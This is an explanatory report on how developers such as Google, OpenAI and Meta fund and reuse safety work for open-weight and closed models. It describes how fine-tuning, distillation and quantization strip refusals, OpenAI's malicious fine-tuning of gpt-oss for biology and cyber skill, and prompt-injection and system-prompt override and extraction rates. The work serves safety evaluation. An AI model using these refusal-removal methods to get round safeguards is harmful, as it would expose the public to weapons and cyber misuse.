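# How AI developers with both open and closed models invest in safety for each

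## The open and closed models of each developer, and what is known of safety spending

Several large AI developers publish some of their language models for anyone to download, but keep others, usually the strongest, on their own servers and charge for access. Google, for example, publishes Gemma and sells access to Gemini. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French company Mistral also have both kinds of model.

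Developers have to train both open and closed models to refuse dangerous requests, test what a determined user could still get from them, and decide whether they are fit for release. A developer might spend more on this work for its open models because it cannot take them back once published, or less because free downloads earn little. Separate safety budgets for open and closed models would largely settle the question, but no developer is known to have published them.

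### Weights, refusals and what publication changes

A language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and the model generates text by repeatedly doing arithmetic with them to predict the next fragment. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters. According to *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a write-up by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, they take up about 60 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 18 in a compressed form that runs on a high-end laptop.

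An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and retrain, whether or not the developer also shares the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through a product or a paid interface.

After its main training run, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and reward it for producing more like them. At this stage the model learns to refuse requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and more training can remove it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, is common; a law firm might use it to teach a model its house style. Fine-tuning on dangerous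 questions paired with answers that comply can produce a model that no longer refuses.

A closed model has other defences, because every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can scan the traffic, suspend an account, add a guard model (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content), quickly replace a faulty version or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses these defences for the copies that people download. It cannot see how those copies are used or block the people using them, and it cannot make anyone install a corrected version. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or train them directly for harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke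 access.

Google's Gemma models give an idea of how widely copies of open models spread. When Gemma 4 launched in April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that downloads had passed one billion by 20 August. The number of users may be much lower, since one user can download the same file many times, but the copies are still in too many places for anyone to recall a model.

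Developers keep some control because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor traffic and close accounts. Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released in October 2026, was available through seven such services on its first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But thehosts hold these powers, and a user who dislikes a host's rules can download the model instead. Running a model of this size takes expensive hardware but not a data centre. Meta ran it on two top-end Apple desktop computers.

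### The current lines

How much an irreversible release matters depends on what the model can do, and the open line is usually well behind.

Google's open models belong to the Gemma 4 generation. Four sizes came out in April 2026, from versions for phones up to one with 31 billion parameters, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a fifth in June. Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still led with Gemma 4 in late November. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Google's newest open release, from December, is also built on Gemma 4. Google describes Gemma 4 as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. That puts it a generation behind Gemini 4 Carbon, the closed model that Artificial Analysis ranked first on its general index in late October. Gemma 4 31B also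 trails Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter closed models. On a test of realistic office work with a human baseline of 1,000 points, Flash-Lite scored 1,141 and Gemma 4 31B scored below 953.

OpenAI released its two open gpt-oss models in August 2025 and listed no successor among its releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026. Its closed model GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). The gap between OpenAI's open and closed models is clearest in their dangerous abilities. OpenAI's published safety framework sets out which of these abilities trigger which safeguards, using a threshold called High and a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b below High in every category it tracks. In *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to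 reach that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Microsoft's open and closed models are harder to compare. Its Phi models are small and open. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presented a 15-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Microsoft released it on 4 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). A still smaller open model, Aion Instruct, has since replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser. Microsoft (2026) previewed it in June, and *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) covered the general release in November.

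Microsoft's own large models are called MAI. The main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, has a trillion parameters, uses 35 billion at a time, and went into private preview in June, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. It was still the reasoning model on offer when Microsoft AI added seven more specialised ones in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI promised that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves, in connection with access through outside hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten, so the MAI line is not closed in quite the way Gemini is. Someone can still cut a user off as long as the weights stay on the host's machines.

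Meta went sixteen months without an open release before Muse Glimmer. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, Muse Glimmer scored 35 in August, against 57 for Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, so these scores can't be compared with its rankings from late October on. In October Meta released its two strongest closed models and, three days later, Muse Spark Open, an open model far larger than Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the closed models, which are built on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark.

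Alibaba releases the weights of many of its Qwen models but keeps the top ones, named Max, closed. Mistral, unusually, has released the weights of a model called Large while keeping one called Medium closed. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it already offered Grok 4. All three companies may have released newer models since those in the table.

| Developer | Open line | Closed line | Gap |
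|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4: April 2026, up to 31B parameters; 12B version June 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon: top of one index in October 2026; size unpublished | One generation |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss: August 2025, about 120B and 20B | GPT-6 series: from September 2026; size unpublished | Thirteen months; below High against Critical in cybersecurity |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning-vision: March 2026, 15B; Aion Instruct: November 2026, 2.3B | MAI-Thinking-1: June 2026, 1T (35B active); seven more MAI models November 2026 | No common score; a large difference in size |
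| Meta | Muse Glimmer: August 2026, 30B; Muse Spark Open: October 2026, 816B (42B active) | Muse Wonder: October 2026; size not known | Glimmer 35 against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2; Wonder has a larger base model than Spark |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B: out by August 2026, index score 38 | Qwen Max series | No common score |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: December 2025, 675B (41B active) | Mistral Medium 3: May 2025; size unpublished | No common score |
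| xAI | Grok 2.5: weights published August 2025 | Grok 4 series: from July 2025; size unpublished | Two generations at the time of release |

### Safety budgets

None of these companies is known to have published a safety budget, headcount or total of computing time that separates its open models from its closed ones. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, but it did not divide the pledge by product. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company's Chief AI Officer to giving the Director of Alignment and Risk sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources", though Meta judges what is sufficient. The director is responsible for both open and closed models, so even an exact figure for that budget would not show the split.

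More usefully, Meta also promises in the same document to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, closed or open, and to include the "time and resources spent" on testing. If it reports these in comparable units for Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, outsiders will be able to compare its investment in testing each model, though the comparison would still leave out training and monitoring.

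Even if developers fully disclosed their safety spending, it would be hard to divide between open and closed models, because the two share so much. Google, for example, puts Gemma 4 through the same infrastructure security protocols as its proprietary models. An accountant could charge the full cost of those protocols to Gemini, which would have needed them anyway, or split it between Gemini and Gemma by some rule. Gemma's safety budget would look tiny or substantial depending on the method, even though the safety work was the same.

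### Indirect signs of spending

The remaining evidence is the safety work described in public documents, of which added training is probably the most telling. Meta states that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because open weights raise considerations of their own, so Meta itself attributes this work to openness. It doesn't say how much training it added, which could be anything from one short run to months of work by a large team. For its closed MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models, one of them mainly for helpfulness and safety, and merged them. It then ran a further round of reward-based training to improve safety and style and to cut needless refusals. Because this training was also meant to improve helpfulness and style, which customers pay for, nobody outside the company could say how much of its cost to count as safety spending.

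The number of safety tests a developer lists is a poor guide to what it spent. A listed test shows that someone looked for a particular danger, and the kind of test gives some indication of cost, but a count treats all tests alike. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations in three areas and then retrained the model as an attacker might in two of them, which takes much more work than putting a set of questions to a finished model. The count also rises with a model's ability. Under Meta's framework, testers typically look at cybersecurity risk once a model can code to a certain standard, and they begin red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for cyber, chemical and biological risks once it does well enough in those fields. A weak open model will therefore get fewer tests than a strong closed one under the same policy, so its shorter list is not evidence of neglect.

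Using outside reviewers shows that a developer was willing to expose its work to people it does not employ. The Safety Advisory Group that reviewed OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss does not count as an outside reviewer because it is internal. Even an outside reviewer's name in a report does not show how long that person had, what access they were given, or whether their findings changed anything. Meta points out that the wider community can independently inspect a model once its weights are published. An open model may therefore receive more outside scrutiny than a closed one at no extra cost to its developer.

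Delaying a release costs a company money, so a delay can be good evidence of investment in safety if the company gives safety as the reason. Elapsed time alone is very weak evidence, because it can have other causes. The sixteen months between Meta's last Llama model and Muse Glimmer overlap with what Meta calls a ground-up overhaul of its AI efforts. Aion Instruct took more than five months to go from preview to general release, but Microsoft had offered the preview for early testing and feedback, and web developers could report many problems unrelated to safety.

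Staff numbers would be the closest substitute for a budget, but companies tend to give job titles instead, and the people named on a technical report may have built the model, tested it or both. Occasionally there is a hint that staff time went to one model line. In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its MAI models, in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Running a consultation and reading the replies takes staff time, but it is not known how many people did this work or whether Phi will benefit.

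The length of a safety report is an unreliable guide to how much testing the developer did. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around those models. A report on a closed flagship also covers the developer's own filters and monitoring, so it can be longer even when the testing was equal. Timing is a somewhat better guide. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, it linked to a model card with detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. Critics will therefore see any faults in that report only after the weights are out. This doesn't show that the testing itself was late, and Meta says the model had met its framework's thresholds for release.

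### Three quantities

All these signs are misleading unless one first decides what to measure. In an invented example, a developer spends 100 units on the safety of its closed flagship and 10 on a small open model, a ratio of ten to one. If the small model's danger counts as 1 and the flagship is 50 times as dangerous, the flagship gets 2 units of spending per unit of danger and the small model gets 10. A third measure is how much openness changed spending on the small model, which depends on what the developer would have spent had it kept that model closed. With the same totals, openness added 3 units if that figure is 7, and reduced spending by 2 if it is 12.

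Total safety spending reflects where a developer assigns its staff and computers, so it will nearly always be higher for the flagship model, even at a company that takes great care over its open models.

Whether protection keeps up with risk depends on spending relative to danger, but danger has no agreed unit. Thresholds only rank models. OpenAI's thresholds place Astra well above gpt-oss-120b, but they don't measure whether it is five times as dangerous or five hundred times. Danger could also be counted as everything an attacker might do with a model after retraining it, or only as the model's marginal risk, the danger its release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. On most of OpenAI's biological evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to matching a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had retrained for harm. By the marginal measure, the release therefore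 added little biological danger, and a modest safety budget would look large relative to that danger.

The extra safety spending caused by openness is the difference between what a developer spends on a model it publishes and what it would have spent had it kept the model closed. This difference bears most directly on whether developers do more safety work when a release can't be undone, but it is also the hardest to observe, because a developer usually does only one of the two. A developer that publishes weights may test more before release, but it has no traffic to monitor or accounts to police for the copies that people run themselves, so the difference can be negative.

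Muse Spark comes closest to a natural experiment because Meta has offered it both as a closed model and as Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the open-weight version of Muse Spark. A difference in ability is therefore unlikely to explain the added safety training. Meta's framework also requires an updated preparedness report when a model goes from closed deployment to open release and the change materially alters the earlier risk assessment. So there was some extra work before release, but Meta has not said how much, or whether it exceeds what Meta saves by not having to monitor downloaded copies.

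## Reusing a closed flagship's safety work in an open model

Developers do much of the safety work on a closed flagship before release, and they can reuse a good deal of it for an open model. They can use the same filter to remove weapons research from both models' training text, and the same questions to test both models. Reuse becomes less dependable once training starts to change the model, and some protections run only on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies of an open model that run elsewhere.

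### Data filtering and pretraining

Before pretraining, the main training run, a developer uses a filter to remove dangerous material from the text the model will see. Most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as dangerous and checking that the filter doesn't also remove ordinary biology. Once the filter exists, applying it to a second body of text takes mainly computing time.

The clearest case is gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for the closed model GPT-4o. Reused filters would probably miss the same kinds of dangerous text they missed for GPT-4o. A mistake at this stage is also expensive to correct. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and a developer that finds a gap in its filters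 afterwards must either repeat the run or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

Google is vaguer about what its open and closed models share. It credits Gemini 3 research and technology for Gemma 4, which could mean almost anything from the architecture to the safety data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does specify that Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini, the component that cuts text into fragments. The report also describes filtering to reduce unsafe output, and the model card adds that the company screened for child sexual abuse material at several stages and removed certain personal data. Neither document identifies these filters as Gemini's. They may well be, since it would be odd for Google to build a second set, but that is a guess.

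### Distillation and refusal training

A developer can also pass on behaviour through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can learn to reproduce the teacher's written answers or to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next fragment of text. If the teacher is a closed flagship that refuses dangerous requests, the developer might hope that the student will refuse them too.

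Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark and also trained it specifically for safety. According to the model card, Meta further trained the model on curated examples of safe behaviour, including how to resist instructions hidden in web pages or files (prompt injection). It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others, to discourage policy violations while preserving help with legitimate requests. Meta also used separate synthetic data to teach the model to handle private information sparingly. Meta may have reused data and reward signals from Muse Spark in these steps, but it still carried out each one for Muse Glimmer.

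Muse Glimmer's results are middling for a model of its size. Hidden instructions succeeded against it in 28.4% of attempts on the Siren AgentDojo test, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. On CI Memories, a privacy test, Muse Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. The card gives no scores on either test for Muse Glimmer's teacher, Muse Spark, so it doesn't show how much of Muse Spark's safety carried over.

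It is unclear whether Gemma 4 had a teacher model. Google used distillation to train Gemma 3 during both pretraining and instruction tuning, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), and Google DeepMind describes the Gemma 4 recipe as similar. But the Gemma 4 report doesn't name a teacher. It does mention removing unsafe or toxic answers from the post-training data, which would matter whether people or another model wrote them.

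OpenAI reused training methods for gpt-oss. It post-trained the models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for its closed reasoning model o3, and taught them to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It also trained them to put a company's standing instructions (the system message) above a user's. In the model card, OpenAI links the data filters to GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning to o3, but names no closed model as the source of the refusal training. Reusing a method saves the developer the research that went into it, but the developer still has to pay for another training run and perhaps for new examples.

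OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b alongside its closed o4-mini, so in this case outsiders can see how well the safety methods carried over. Refusals carried over well. On a harder set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in 83.2% of threatening harassment cases, compared with 69.5% for o4-mini, though it did slightly worse on violent wrongdoing (81.7% compared with 84.5%). The two models performed about equally against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

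The ranking of system messages above user messages carried over less well to the open model. When users tried to override the system message, gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78.0% of cases and o4-mini in 91.7%. When they tried to extract it, the scores were 83.2% and 99.3%. OpenAI did not know why gpt-oss-120b did worse. The weakness is a particular problem for an open model, because a company that runs gpt-oss on its own machines may rely on the system message to set its rules.

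### Experiments on distilled models

Published experiments give good reason not to rely on distillation to transfer refusals from a closed model to an open one. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on the outputs of larger models from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instruction-following examples. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

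Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to transfer safety from a closed model to open ones. They collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, trained three open models on those answers, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. On the test prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, but all three open models gave unsafe answers more often after training than before.

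| Experiment | Student | Test | Unsafe answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MultiJail | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | MultiJail | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| | Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 5.7% | 8.3% |

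The rows from Budathoki and colleagues show the largest rise in each model family. On AdvBench, an easier test, the rises were only two to six points. Fine-tuning the Gemma student on the same harmless examples without a teacher raised its SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2%, so in that case the further training itself seems to have caused the rise. For the Llama student, fine-tuning alone raised the HarmBench figure to 22.5%, but distillation raised it much higher.

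Formatting also affected the results. The figures in the table come from training with the special markers that separate a user's turn from a model's. When the researchers removed those markers for both teacher and student, the Gemma student's score on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. They concluded that the student's format is the main cause, but their results make this doubtful, because using the markers for the student alone raised HarmBench success by less than two points in the two families they checked. The worst losses appeared when both models used the markers.

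Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the teacher's more careful answers. A grading model classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject safely rather than simply declining. Removing these responses reduced the damage and left two of the students safer than before distillation. The small rise for Llama was not statistically significant, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs.

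A student model can pick up its teacher's attitude to harm from training data unrelated to safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a teacher to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. They then trained students only on each version's correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions. In later management scenarios, a Qwen 2.5 7B student of the cautious teacher avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time, against 31.0% for a student of the reckless one. A second pair of students, based on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, differed by 23.5 percentage points. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and the students showed no consistent pattern on refusal tests. A flagship's general caution may therefore carry over to its student even when its refusals do not. A flaw in the flagship's character could also carry over,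 and safety training after distillation reduced this problem but did not remove it.

Other results are mixed. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for the model it started from. But a teacher that fails two thirds of the time is a poor stand-in for a commercial flagship. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports a successful deliberate transfer from a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of a set of harmless requests. The students learned the safety behaviour without becoming needlessly restrictive.

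Repair after distillation can also take little compute, at least in small models. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted student models without access to the data used to distil them. In students of up to 760 million parameters, their measure of ethical judgement improved by 5 to 9% and truthfulness by 2 to 5%, while the models' ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%. The team used three workstation graphics cards for all its experiments. They did not test refusals, and Muse Glimmer is about forty times larger than the largest of those students.

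These experiments don't show that Muse Glimmer or Gemma is unsafe. They used small student models and mostly light retraining, whereas a large developer controls the teacher, the data and everything that happens afterwards. But the experiments do suggest that Meta was right to do separate safety training.

### Compression

Many people run only compressed copies of open models, usually made by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Meta published two versions of Muse Glimmer at roughly 4 bits per weight and reported average accuracy losses of 0.2% and 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks. The model card includes no refusal scores for the compressed versions.

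A compressed model can keep its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of the answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst was a version of Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ. None of the six combinations using Q4_K_M, the format of Meta's smaller file, fell into this group. Their refusal rates changed by less than three percentage points under the study's main grader, although one of the six still failed the wider safety checks. Muse Glimmer's compressed files are probably fine on this evidence, but a direct test would be more convincing and would take little effort.

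Smaller studies have found mixed results on the risks of 4-bit compression. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused a harmful request at normal precision but complied after compression to NF4, a 4-bit format. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NF4 preserved refusals fairly well in models that handle images. Both studies found more serious damage from pruning, which deletes weights. In the image models, refusals broke down sharply once pruning had removed between 30% and 50% of the weights.

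A developer can avoid some of this by compressing earlier. OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss's weights to 4.25 bits each before post-training, so the models learned to refuse in the format people download. Google DeepMind likewise trained the compressed versions of Gemma 4 to tolerate low precision.

### Tests and release review

Safety tests are among the easiest things to reuse. Specialists are needed to write biology questions that separate real expertise from textbook knowledge, and to write the marking scheme, but running the same questions on another model takes computing time and some checking. OpenAI graded gpt-oss on a set of difficult conversations it had introduced with ChatGPT agent, a closed product. It also reused some tests for dangerous abilities that it had already run on a version of o4-mini retrained to cause harm. Google DeepMind says it puts Gemma 4 through the same safety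 evaluations as Gemini, but that doesn't mean the two models did equally well.

Meta tested Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risk but inferred its ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had been rated moderate or lower in both areas. Meta reasoned that Muse Glimmer should be no more dangerous because it is broadly weaker. This takes almost no extra work, and the reasoning is sensible for the model as Meta released it.

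The inference is less secure once other people retrain the model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning at a single 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Someone could use this fine-tuning to specialise the model in hacking, and the student might then overtake its teacher in that field despite being weaker in general. The inference would also fail if Muse Spark's rating took account of protections on Meta's servers. The model card has no information on whether it did.

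The people who approve a closed flagship's release can also review an open model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examined gpt-oss, and Meta's Preparedness Team assessed Muse Glimmer even though the model was too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's framework. When the committee already exists, the second review takes less work, mostly reading and meetings. But the flagship's safety documents don't cover every question about an open release, especially what an attacker could do with the weights.

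### Protections that stay on the server

The account monitoring and classifiers on a developer's servers don't carry over to its open model. The developer can publish a similar classifier, but anyone running the model privately can leave it out. OpenAI warns that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to add safeguards to match those in its paid service. It also advises them to filter or summarise the model's written reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI deliberately did not train that reasoning to follow its content rules.

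Only part of the infrastructure security that Gemma 4 shares with Google's proprietary models remains useful after Google releases the weights. People who download the finished model still benefit from protection against tampering, but the weights no longer need to be protected from theft.

Test results can also depend on server protections. Google DeepMind ran its Gemma 4 safety tests with filters switched off, which is how downloaders are likely to run the model. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer together with safeguards that screen prompts and responses. Those results apply to people who install comparable safeguards and may overstate the model's safety for everyone else.

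The argument that a closed flagship is safe enough to release may not work for an open model. A developer might release a closed model that could help with a serious cyberattack because a classifier will catch most such requests and staff will close the accounts of people who keep trying. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without those safeguards, and it still has the dangerous ability. OpenAI therefore based its argument for gpt-oss on the model's abilities. It argued that the larger gpt-oss model stayed below the High threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity even after the company had retrained it for harm.

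### A simple cost sum

If a developer spends *F* on safety work that *n* models can share, plus *a* on each model, the total cost is *F* + *na* and the average per model is *F*/*n* + *a*. In an invented example where *F* is 100, *n* is 5 and *a* is 4, the total is 120 and the average is 24. Leaving out the open model would save only 4, while building the same protection for it from scratch would cost 104.

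The open model's protection depends on how much of F reaches it. Say that 60 of the 100 went on filters, training methods and tests, and 40 on server protections. The open model can use none of the 40. If nine tenths of the rest carries over, it has the benefit of 54 units of shared work plus its own 4, or 58. If distillation and compression leave only three tenths, it has 22. Added spending is 4 in both cases. (Money is a crude measure of protection, of course, and a weak model may need less of it. If this one needs 30, then 58 is ample and 22 is too little.)

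This second calculation does not depend on the number of models, n. Spreading F over ten models instead of five lowers the average cost per model but does not change how safe any of them is.

An open model can therefore be well protected with little added spending if the inherited work survives and the model raises few new dangers. Low added spending is a bad sign if the flagship relied mainly on safeguards that ran on its servers, if the developer has not tested the files it publishes, or if publication creates a need that F never covered, such as finding out what a hostile user could do by retraining the model. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that spent 4 and kept nine tenths of the shared work from one that spent 4 and kept three tenths unless the developer reports the same safety tests for both the flagship and the open model.

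## Testing how dangerous an open model can be made: OpenAI and gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make the model by retraining it. Its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). This testing is the clearest case of a developer doing extra safety work because a model was going to be open.

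OpenAI had little precedent for testing how dangerous gpt-oss could be made. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025), and developers of other open models had tended to estimate the danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give Google's first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report as examples. They object that a refusal rate describes only the model as released, whereas a determined attacker would modify it.

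### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialist data. This attacker could spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI staff simulated the attacker using the training software behind the company's reasoning models. The simulated attacker was therefore better equipped than almost anyone outside a leading AI company.

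Retraining a model and building one are less distinct than they sound, because the imagined attacker could also afford the computing time to build one. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. But the attacker presumably lacks the expertise and data to build a model, and the money for the failed runs that come before a good one.

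The researchers left out AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to speed up AI research), the third ability that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold for it and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. They kept the retrained models private and described the training only in outline.

### Removing refusals, then adding skill

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, using a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

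The researchers then trained the model to be more skilled. In biology, it practised on specialist questions while using a web browser, because OpenAI had already found that browsing raises scores on tests of biological danger. Some of the material came from public datasets and some from work with outside experts. The researchers also built exercises for the model's worst weakness, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

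For cybersecurity, OpenAI's researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites with solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use as a test.

### Results in biology

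The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had treated another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology since July 2025.

The researchers used four main tests. One has long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. The task is the same in TroubleshootingBench, but the 52 procedures were written up by scientists from their own work and are not available online.

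| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk | about 20% | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Significantly above |

The largest change was on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. Much of that increase came from removing the refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, which suggests that an attacker could get a good part of the effect without the specialist data.

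Retraining helped much less with laboratory troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, every model OpenAI tested for the model card scored below the median expert's 42%. On tacit knowledge, o3 is ahead in the card but one point behind in the study. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so a difference of this size isn't surprising.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average across four written tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and probed it by hand. OpenAI reports that the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth across the whole assessment, so matching o3 on written questions doesn't seem to have carried over to harder work.

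OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. The comparison with o3 supports this, but it can't show how far below the threshold the model was, because outsiders don't know how far below it o3 was. The finding also depends heavily on the model's weakness at debugging procedures. If later training fixed that weakness, the case for placing the model below High would be much weaker.

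### Results in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the retraining barely helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI's card puts the retrained model 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, no model succeeded unaided. (The study implies that some succeeded with hints, while the card reports that none did.)

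The two methods that had worked in biology helped little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked security knowledge.

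Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additions raised its score by more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. The researchers estimated the effect of repeated attempts with the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

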